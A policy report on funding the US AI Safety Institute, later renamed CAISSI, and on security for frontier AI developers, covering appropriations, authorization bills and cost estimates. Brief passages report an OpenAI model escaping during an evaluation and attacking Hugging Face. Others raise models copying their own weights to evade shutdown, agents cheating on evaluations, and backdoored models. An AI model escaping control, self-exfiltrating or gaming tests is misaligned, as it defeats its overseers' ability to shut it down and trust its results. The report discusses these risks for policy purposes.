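# Funding the US AI Safety Institute and Strengthening Security at Leading AI Companies

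## The institute, the AI companies and the two proposals

The US AI Safety Institute is a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The government founded it in 2023 and has since renamed it twice. Over the same period, a number of writers on AI policy have argued both that Congress should give the institute a much larger budget and that the companies building the strongest models should protect them far better against theft and intrusion. These writers see both measures as preparation that should start before anyone can tell how dangerous AI will become.

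### Frontier developers and model weights

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The American group is small. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required the makers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and security measures to the government. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) say the rule would have affected about five companies.

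Defining the leading AI companies in law has proved difficult. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a model that matched the best available, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes the experiments before the final run, so the true cost was higher. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should write the definition and keep it current, because amending a statute takes too long. A compulsory security rule would need such a definition to determine which companies it binds, but the institute's budget does not depend on one.

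These companies most need to guard the files containing their model weights, the very large set of numerical values that are adjusted during training until a model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. A developer normally keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, so it can filter out requests for help with a weapon, log who asked for what, and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights to other machines avoids all of these controls. Some models are also trained to refuse dangerous requests, and that behavior is stored in the weights themselves, but a thief can remove much of it with a little further training.

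The developer also cannot get a stolen copy back. It still has its own files, so it may not notice the theft. The thief can make more copies, and nothing in the weights lets the developer switch them off remotely. In an incident that became public in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got onto the open internet during an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides infrastructure for AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the model was running on OpenAI's servers throughout, so OpenAI could deactivate it and lock it away once the company found out. They worry that a later model might copy its own weights to rented computers elsewhere, where no single party could reliably shut it down. The developer could not reliably shut down a copy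 held by a human thief either.

If a developer discovers before release that a model is dangerous, it can hold the model back until safeguards are ready. Winter and Bullock also point out that this does little good if a foreign government already has the weights.

Besides weights, rivals want algorithmic insights, the know-how for training a strong model. They can also copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones so far, publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal these open-weight models, and their developers cannot withdraw them.

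### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and publishes technical standards. NIST does not police companies, and neither did the institute, which relied on their voluntary cooperation. Leading developers had promised the administration that they would share details of their models and follow its guidelines on testing. According to the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute reached its first formal agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the two governments' first joint evaluation.

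The institute's name first changed under President Trump. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, he had described the institute as a place where companies could have a model checked, adding "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

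The institute's name lost the word "safety", and its emphasis moved towards innovation, standards and foreign competition, but its work changed less. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the institute into law, told a hearing in January 2026 that it had served "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

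The institute's latest name almost certainly follows from a presidential order of late September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's instruction that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the official source for the new name but doesn't date the change, which probably came between late September and early November. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by 30 September. On 8 November the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), wrote that the institute had been CAISI "until recently".

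The order defines "Super Intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law already covers as artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. "SI systems" in the institute's documents should therefore mean AI systems in general, not the hypothetical AI far beyond human ability that researchers have long called "superintelligence".

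### What the institute does

The list of tasks that NIST now publishes for the institute is nearly word for word the one the Commerce Department issued in June 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI". The institute's work is mainly testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, gets access to their models, in some cases before release, and evaluates them. It is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the list names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The institute runs unclassified evaluations itself and coordinates with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies on classified ones.

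The institute's other large task is evaluating foreign models. It looks at what they can do, how widely people are adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors or other hidden behaviour. Open-weight models are easier to evaluate because the institute can download them without anyone's agreement. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST announced, and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out that June. Fist and colleagues cite the DeepSeek evaluation when they estimate that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about eight months, and much of their argument about the American lead depends on that estimate.

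The institute also writes guidelines for tests run by others. One draft, open for public comment until 22 February 2027, is about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a cyberattack. Another document covers how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. NIST has published work on the statistics of evaluations, and the institute has written on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on them. This kind of testing is new, and much of the institute's effort goes into making the results meaningful.

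The institute cannot block a model's release. A developer breaks no rule by declining to sign an agreement, and one that signs may still release a model that gets a bad result. The Associated Press contrasted this with the car industry, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards.

In 2026 the government continued to rely on voluntary measures. An order that Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September AI company leaders signed further voluntary commitments on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight. The wider government can hold a model back.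 Fist and colleagues refer to restrictions that it placed on deployment after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The institute's published remit gives it no such power. The closest thing it has to leverage is an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government buys AI.

### The two proposals

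The first proposal is that Congress should increase the institute's funding and sustain it. An appropriation is a law that provides money for one fiscal year, so a large one doesn't guarantee another. The Associated Press put the institute's allocation at $10 million a year, while Fist and colleagues ask for at least $84 million. The call for steady support also concerns the institute's legal basis. It began as an administration's initiative, and Obernolte argued for a statute so that each new administration would not have to "spin up a brand-new agency".

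People who agree that the institute should last disagree about its purpose, so anyone who asks Congress for a larger institute is also taking a side in that disagreement. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported Obernolte's plan at the January hearing but said the institute should focus on standards. Fist and colleagues want a much more active institute, with staff posted inside frontier developers, a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and contracts that pay companies for safety and security work. They regard $84 million as a minimum and say the institute's autonomy matters more than its size.

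The second proposal is that frontier AI companies should have protection strong enough for the attackers they should expect. For a company whose files could shift the balance of power between states, those attackers include criminals, disloyal employees and foreign intelligence services. This work is called security hardening, and it covers theft, sabotage and intrusion. The research organisation RAND has a five-step scale for how much protection is enough, and Fist and colleagues want government guidelines aimed at the top two steps.

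Companies would do most of the security work themselves, so the proposal to government is about how to get them to do it. Winter and Bullock suggest detailed voluntary standards, with compliance as a condition of federal grants and contracts, much as the Pentagon already requires of its suppliers. They also want intelligence agencies to tell developers what foreign governments are trying to obtain. Fist and colleagues would have the institute and the National Security Agency write the guidelines, while the Pentagon and others build a highly secure data centre as a prototype. Under their plan the two proposals overlap, because a better-funded institute would help set the security standard. The administration is already committed to the goal in principle, since the June order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026).

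### Who asks for both, and what they mean by preparation

Miles Brundage made an early call for both proposals in October 2024, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He had been OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can), and he judged that neither the company nor the world was ready. The essay asks Congress to "robustly fund" the institute. It also calls better safety and security at the frontier quite urgent, since dozens of companies would have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years. In March 2025 Anthropic put both requests to the White House. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, lists a stronger institute and security standards for AI companies among its main points. Anthropic told the White House that it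 expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. As a frontier developer, it also has a commercial interest in government help against theft.

Other papers come close to making both proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* combines them by proposing an enlarged institute with its own high-security computing facilities. AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*, a companion to a widely read scenario in which humanity loses control of AI, imagines governments spending tens of billions on preparing for AGI. It lists the security of weights and algorithmic secrets among the work that helps, but does not mention the institute. The fullest versions are the two from 2026, by Winter and Bullock in April and by Fist and colleagues in August. Fist and colleagues were responding to an open letter in which more than 1,300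 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing automated AI research.

These writers use "preparation" to mean building the ability to act while leaving the decision to act for later. Winter and Bullock contrast it with leaving AI to the market and with writing strict rules now for systems that nobody yet understands. A prepared government would have informed staff, working channels for sensitive information and adaptable legal powers, and it would impose almost nothing on companies in the meantime. Fist and colleagues turn a similar idea into a test for what they call "low-regret" measures. Among other things, a measure must be cheap or clearly useful even if the feared risks never arrive, and it must not put the more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. The two essays differ sharply on how much to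 spend. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", because they think even a 5 percent chance of helping would repay the cost many times over.

Both measures take a long time to put in place, which is the main reason they appear on the same lists. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers would take years. A developer also cannot secure a finished data centre against a foreign intelligence service in a few weeks, because that requires vetted staff, redesigned networks and sometimes different buildings. Winter and Bullock add that no AI company has decades of experience with anything as complex as the government's system of classification and clearances.

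People can support both measures without agreeing on how dangerous AI will become. Someone who expects only ordinary commercial progress can still want the government to know what a Chinese model can do, and want to keep American companies' most valuable files from foreign spies. Winter and Bullock, however, base their argument for near-unlimited spending on a real possibility that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years. They state this premise but expressly decline to defend it. A reader who thinks that possibility remote could accept both measures but favor spending far less.

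## How the institute is funded and how much it receives

Congress has given the institute about $10 million for each fiscal year since FY2024, which began on 1 October 2023. NIST's laboratories together received $843.9 million for FY2026. The law that funds them also funds the Justice Department, NASA and several other agencies, and totaled $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

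The institute is too small to have its own account. NIST pays for it out of its laboratory budget, and Congress specifies the amount in a statement published alongside the law. The institute's budget therefore depends on successive decisions by NIST, the Commerce Department, the White House and Congress.

### From the request to the spending plan

NIST starts work on a budget more than a year before the money arrives. It sends a request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The President then sends Congress a budget for the whole government. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a NIST slide presentation, shows that work on different budget years overlaps. In June 2026 Congress was still working on FY2027 while NIST and the Commerce Department were preparing FY2028. An idea that NIST's staff put forward this winter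 would probably have to wait for FY2029, which begins in October 2028, unless the White House or Congress took it up directly.

The President's request doesn't bind Congress. The House and Senate appropriations committees write their own versions of twelve annual bills, one of which covers Commerce, Justice and the science agencies. With each bill, a committee publishes a report on how it wants the money spent. For FY2026, the Senate committee published its report in July 2025 and the House committee published its report in September.

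House and Senate negotiators released a compromise bill on 5 January 2026, after a record-breaking government shutdown. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded. His budget had requested far less for NIST, but Congress mostly ignored the proposed cuts.

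The negotiators set the institute's share in the joint explanatory statement, which they published with the bill and which the agencies must follow. In it, the negotiators told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" of its AI funding through the institute.

Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole and a maximum for the institute. NIST would break the instruction if it spent $54 million on AI, but not if it spent $4 million on the institute and the rest of the required amount on other AI research. Press reports that the institute "received $10 million" omit that this was a maximum. An administration that lost interest in the institute could shrink it without asking Congress for a new law.

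NIST also had to send Congress a spending plan within 45 days of the law, by early March. In slides dated 27 March, when the fiscal year was nearly half over, Gates and Szakal still showed the plan under review inside the executive branch. Once the plan is settled, NIST needs the appropriations committees' approval to cut a program named in the statement or move its money elsewhere.

### What the institute has received so far

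The $10 million for FY2026 matched what the institute had received in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress never passed a regular FY2025 bill for the Commerce Department, which ran the whole year on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. The flat figure for that year therefore does not mean that Congress considered the institute's needs and chose the same amount again.

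NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a slightly different figure for the institute's existing base, $11 million. It also puts the whole AI program at $56 million, compared with the $55 million minimum in the explanatory statement. NIST doesn't explain the extra million, but the difference is too small to matter much.

The institute has also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs for federal technology projects. NIST records a $4.3 million transfer from that agency in FY2025 "for IT modernization". This is probably part of the loan, though NIST doesn't connect it with the institute. Some analysts put the institute's income at about $15 million a year, in effect adding half of the loan to the annual $10 million. That is a fair estimate of what the institute could spend for a time, but it can't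 plan on the loan because the money will run out.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Amount for the institute | With the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Enacted | $10 million | About $15 million |
| FY2025 | Enacted (stopgap for the full year) | $10 million | About $15 million |
| FY2026 | Enacted | Up to $10 million (NIST counts $11 million) | $10 million to $15 million, depending on how much of the loan is left |
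| FY2027 | President's request | $27 million | |
| FY2027 | House committee's bill, May 2026 | No separate sum in the bill | |
| FY2027 | Senate committee's draft, November 2026 | No separate sum in the committee's summary | |
| FY2027 | Stopgap law to 11 December 2026 | Roughly the FY2026 rate | |

Congress lets NIST keep its research money until it is spent, so NIST does not always use an appropriation in the year it arrives. In FY2025 NIST had $51 million for AI and committed only $38.2 million of it. For FY2026 it planned to commit $70 million, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation, presumably by using money left over from earlier years. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and it is unclear how much of the leftover money was the institute's. Something other than the size of the appropriation seems to have limited NIST's AI spending in FY2025. One possible cause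 is staffing, since the work depends on hiring specialists and the AI program had the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff that year.

### The request and the bills for FY2027

The President's budget for FY2027 requested $27 million for the institute. NIST's budget submission reaches that total by adding an increase of $16.053 million to the base of $11 million. Gates and Szakal's slides, also an official source, incorrectly give $28 million because they add the whole $17.0 million increase in NIST's AI program. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, splits that increase into $16.053 million for expanding the institute and $0.947 million to adjust for rising costs across the AI program.

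About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million to research and published evaluations. NIST would create 34 new posts and expects them to be filled for about three quarters of the year on average. Their salaries would total $3.7 million in the first year, so most of the increase would pay for other things, such as research contracts, equipment and computing services.

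The request more than doubles the institute's budget while cutting NIST's total laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Fundamental and applied measurement science, NIST's traditional work, would lose $52.9 million, quantum research $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. AI is the only laboratory program the administration asked to increase.

The House committee's version would give the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the President's $729.2 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), which the committee approved in May 2026, provides $1.0 billion for the NIST account that includes the laboratories, but $274.6 million of that is reserved for local projects that individual members requested. The remaining $725.4 million is a cut of $118.5 million, or 14 percent, from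 the laboratories' FY2026 funding. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats cite the same cut in their summary of the bill.

The House bill sets no amount for the institute. Appropriators usually put such an amount in the committee's report, and for FY2026 they used the explanatory statement. But even if they matched the President's $27 million, NIST would have to take the extra $16 million from its other research unless Congress also raised the total laboratory budget, which is $3.8 million smaller than he requested.

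Six months later, on 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its own bill for Commerce, Justice and science. The text is marked as a draft for the committee's use "in preparation for markup", the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion and lists artificial intelligence among the fields the money should support, but it has no figure for the institute. It also doesn't separate NIST's laboratories from its other accounts, so the $1.1 billion can't be compared with the House's $725.4 million.

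NIST's budget could not fit the sums that outside advocates want without new money. Fist and colleagues' minimum of $84 million is more than the $73 million that the President requested for all of NIST's AI work, and almost 12 percent of the House's laboratory budget. But it is only about 0.1 percent of the Senate committee's $81.1 billion draft bill, so appropriators could easily find the money by taking it from across the bill.

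### Why authorization is not money

Most of the public argument over the institute's budget in 2026 has been about an authorization bill, which would not provide any money. An authorization is a law that creates a program or gives it legal permission to exist, and it may set a ceiling on what Congress should spend. Congress provides the money through appropriations, which different committees write. A program usually has both, but neither guarantees the other. Congress has, however, funded the institute since FY2024 without a statute that establishes it.

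The leading authorization bill is Representative Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would not itself provide the money. Appropriators would still decide whether to give the institute all, part, or none of it.

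The bill would also require the Commerce Secretary to report the institute's budget to Congress every year, which would make the budget much easier to follow than it is now. The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay rules. The whole section would expire five years after it became law. If Trump signed the bill this winter, the institute's legal basis would run out partway through FY2032, the last year for which the bill authorizes money.

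The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, but several members thought $20 million was too low. The figure reflected a limit on what the committee would put in its bill more than an estimate of the institute's needs. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said he supported a higher number but wanted to authorize the institute "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte withdrew the amendment, along with another that would have lifted the cap on expert hires. He conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much the institute needed, and expected a better estimate by the time the bill reached the House floor.

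At the hearing on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte said the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources" but did not name a figure. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said that she would have backed the $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop. The committee members therefore disagreed mostly about tactics. A bill with a small amount attracts fewer objections, and members can raise the amount later.

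A low authorization could still do some harm. If Congress passed the bill as it left the committee, the ceiling would be $20 million, which is $7 million less than the President requested for FY2027. Appropriators can and do exceed authorized levels, but a member who wanted to hold down the institute's budget could cite the $20 million as the amount Congress had agreed on.

The $100 million remains in a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call reported that the bipartisan framework Obernolte is drafting with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would establish the institute in law but also override many state AI laws. States and their supporters have good reason to oppose that part, and the institute's funding would have to wait until that dispute is settled.

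### Money from other places

The Commerce Department has a few ways to add to the institute's budget without a larger appropriation, but all of them are limited and most still depend on Congress.

The simplest way to give the institute more money is to move it within NIST. About $45 million of the $56 million for AI in FY2026 goes to work outside the institute, and NIST could in principle shift some of it. However, the explanatory statement caps the institute's funding and requires the committees' approval before NIST cuts one named program to fund another. Moving the money would also weaken the measurement research that the institute's evaluations partly depend on. Leftover money is a little easier to use. NIST began FY2026 with $81 million uncommitted in its research account, although other laboratories had claims on much of it.

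Another source is the department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which collects expired, unspent appropriations that would otherwise return to the Treasury. The department can use the fund to modernize technology and facilities, so it could plausibly pay for the institute's computers, but it is poorly suited to salaries, which recur every year. NIST's own research money doesn't expire, so the money in the fund would have to come from elsewhere in the department.

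Members of Congress have also proposed a nonprofit foundation that could raise private money for NIST, as a similar foundation does for the National Institutes of Health. Donors could provide money faster than Congress and would not be bound by federal pay scales. But the potential donors with the most money and the strongest interest in AI testing are AI companies and their investors. If the institute depended on their gifts, it would be judging its donors' products, so the foundation would need strict rules on who could give and for what.

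Other agencies can pay NIST for work. The Justice Department already transfers $1.5 million a year for NIST's work on law enforcement standards, and the institute has its agreement with the General Services Administration. Defense and intelligence agencies would be natural customers because they want to know what foreign models can do. This may be the most promising of the four routes, because it ties money to a service that somebody wants. However, the customer chooses the work. An agency buying a chatbot might pay to test it, but has little reason to pay for research into dangers outside its mission.

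None of these routes is likely to raise the institute's funding from $10 million to $84 million. They could cover a gap for a year or two, as the modernization loan did, or pay for a particular project.

### Where the money stands in December 2026

Two months into FY2027, the institute is still operating on last year's budget. Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September that funds the government until 11 December. By 30 November none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The latest report, The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), showed no new funding law as of 3 December.

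Another stopgap is likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that nobody was talking about finishing the regular bills, only about a further extension into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House wants the extension to run to 31 March, while Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, prefers February, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The main dispute is over money for the war in Iran, which some Democrats want to restrict, and is unrelated to AI.

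A stopgap is especially bad for the institute because the institute is supposed to be growing, and such a law by default holds most programs at their existing level and provides nothing for new ones. The administration can ask Congress for exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies, and it sent a 12-page list of them on 23 November. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) mentions $5 billion for missile defense, $2 billion for NASA's moon program and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious disease, among others. The article does not mention the institute. Unless the institute appears elsewhere on the list, the administration asked in April to more than double the institute's budget but did not ask Congress in November to let the increase begin.

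If the next stopgap runs to the end of March, half of FY2027 will have passed before the institute can get its increase. Even if Congress then granted the full $27 million, NIST would have six months left in the fiscal year to hire for the new posts. It could keep unspent money for later years, but the hiring would still be delayed.

The final decision would also fall to a new Congress, as Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. The law firm Akin, in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), expects that an extension to 31 March would let Democrats revisit spending levels and add new conditions. Bills that have not become law die with the old Congress, so the House and Senate drafts for FY2027 would then be only starting points for negotiation. Unless both chambers passed H.R. 9363 first, it would die too, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

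## The case for a larger budget

Most people who want Congress to spend more on the institute start by pointing out that the companies building the strongest AI models know far more about them than the government, which still has to make decisions about them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument. In 2026 it also estimated that a well-staffed institute would cost $84 million a year, the same amount Fist and colleagues request.

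### Why supporters want the government to test models itself

IFP argues that officials must actively seek out the information they need. Companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors, and public information mostly circulates among experts rather than across government. The few briefings policymakers get are, in IFP's words, "high-level and sanitized". IFP lists questions that nobody in government has the staff to answer properly. How capable can an open-weight model become before it creates an unacceptable risk of biological attack? Do foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe to use in critical infrastructure? Could an attacker exploit the AI systems that agencies already run on classified networks?

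A company can answer some of these questions about its own model, but it has a commercial reason to interpret the results favorably, and it can't test a rival's unreleased model. IFP wants a government team that can "produce answers the market won't".

The argument is strongest for tests of whether a model would help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. Testers have to know which steps in building one are difficult, and much of that knowledge is classified. A company can check whether its model answers a dangerous question, but often can't tell whether the answer would bring anyone closer to a working weapon. IFP expects the institute to develop these tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ the specialists. Private firms can do much more of the work in cybersecurity, where most of the expertise is commercial.

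Private testing firms are an alternative to a larger institute. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted them, but the companies can limit a firm's access or stop using it, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has said that the government wants to check safety claims itself. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he said in an October interview quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The institute is also more independent than a contractor because no AI company pays for its work. But its access depends on voluntary agreements, so a company could deny it access too, and a larger budget would not change that.

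### Who agrees, and for what reasons

Support for a larger budget runs from AI safety groups to free-market conservatives, but they want the money for different reasons.

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centrist think tank Third Way, Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and a software industry association. They argued that NIST's work on measuring AI would help the United States keep its technological lead and build public trust in AI, which would support further innovation while protecting the public from harm. They asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and the institute but did not propose a figure. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation,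 had made a similar case in January when the House passed the FY2026 bill. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, quotes him as saying that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI".

*Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in June in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the AI Safety Institute has the right focus but needs more capacity. Under this proposal, extra money would fund more of the AI Safety Institute's current work, while others who want a larger budget would also like it to return to the broader safety agenda of its early years.

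Kratsios, the White House science adviser, discusses the budget mainly in terms of recruitment. FedScoop reported that he told the July hearing that the government should attract talented people to "come for tours of duty" testing models, and that this takes resources. At the same hearing, Obernolte focused on workload, saying that the attack on Hugging Face had made the institute's mission more urgent and that he expects the mission to matter more as models improve.

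OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press. This is notable because the institute tests OpenAI's products, but the company could also benefit. A favorable result from a respected government tester could reassure customers, and voluntary testing is less burdensome than a licensing law. These motives don't make the request wrong, but OpenAI is not a disinterested party.

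These supporters could all back the same appropriation and then disagree about how the institute should spend it. A member of Congress who cares about competition with China would assign the next ten employees to foreign models. A safety group would probably have them study whether American models can escape their developers' control. The institute's published task list explicitly covers foreign models, so members focused on China are more likely to get what they want.

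### What $84 million would pay for

IFP took the institute's tasks from Lutnick's June 2025 announcement and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It sorted them into four workstreams, estimated how many people each would need, and priced two versions of the institute.

The limited version would cost $26 million a year. It would run its main evaluations on new American and foreign models, write basic standards, hold two meetings a year with outside groups and do some research on how other countries use AI. The equipped version would cost $84 million and carry out every task. It could also help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects, and help set up a center where banks, utilities and other operators would report AI-enabled attacks. The President's FY2027 request of $27 million would pay for roughly the limited version. IFP points out that the administration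 prepared that request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made large-scale automated cyberattacks much more plausible.

IFP bases its estimate on the cost of one employee. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices, equipment and administration, which gives about $351,000 per person. Dividing the cost of each of the four workstreams by that figure gives almost exactly a whole number of people, so IFP seems to have budgeted them purely as staff. The table below uses those staff numbers. Its last four costs are worked out backwards from $84 million using IFP's percentages.

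| Part of the estimate | Cost per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Four workstreams together | $52.0 million | 148 |
| Leadership, operations and other support staff | About $13 million | About 36 |
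| Other overhead (10 percent of staff costs) | About $6 million | |
| Contracts and grants (10 percent of staff costs and overhead) | About $7 million | |
| Computing (8 percent of staff costs and overhead) | About $6 million | |
| Total | $84 million | About 184 |

The workstreams total $52 million, and the remaining $32 million pays for the people who run the institute, general overhead, outside experts and computing. The figure for support staff looks high. IFP says it allowed one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, in line with similar organizations, which would mean 15 to 25 support staff and a total budget of $74 million to $79 million. The table lists 36 support staff, which may include leaders and briefing staff whom IFP counted separately. IFP describes the total as "up to $84M", but a total in the high $70 millions would fit its published method just as well.

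By the same calculation, the limited version would need about 57 staff in total. The institute would therefore need more than three times as many people to do everything the administration has asked of it as it would to do only the essentials.

### Which assumptions matter most

The number of employees and the cost of each one determine nearly all of the total, because IFP calculates the other items as percentages of staff costs. Each extra person adds about $456,000, including overhead, contracts and computing. If the institute could manage with a fifth fewer people, it would need about $17 million less.

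The salary assumption matters almost as much. NIST's planned salaries for its 34 new posts in FY2027 average about $145,000 for a full year. If the whole institute averaged that, the $84 million would fall to about $62 million. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers, so the errors partly cancel out.

The multiplier of 1.8 is harder to judge. IFP took it from the ratio of operating costs to salaries at NIST, which runs many physics and chemistry laboratories. An office that tests software may need less equipment, although it does need secure rooms and networks for classified work. A multiplier of 1.5 would bring the total to $70 million. IFP also adds 10 percent for other overhead, some of which the multiplier may already cover. Removing the 10 percent would lower IFP's estimate by $7 million to $8 million.

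Computing, at about $6 million, has little effect on the total budget unless that estimate is badly wrong. Doubling the computing estimate would bring the total to about $90 million. Testing a finished model is fairly cheap, but some research needs much more computing, such as training models with deliberate backdoors to see whether testers can find them. IFP says that work on backdoors and resistance to attack could absorb many more staff before returns diminished.

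An institute that did everything on the list would therefore probably cost between $60 million and $90 million. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill is too little for even the limited version. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Transformer for its article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that with $20 million the institute could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

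IFP also compares the $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter and with less than an hour of the Pentagon's budget. Those comparisons show that the government could afford the money, but not that the institute would spend it well. IFP's comparison with Britain is weaker. It says the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does, but the result depends on which British budget one uses. With total public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion in Britain and federal spending of roughly $7 trillion in the United States, the figure is closer to $350 million.

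### Pay and recruitment

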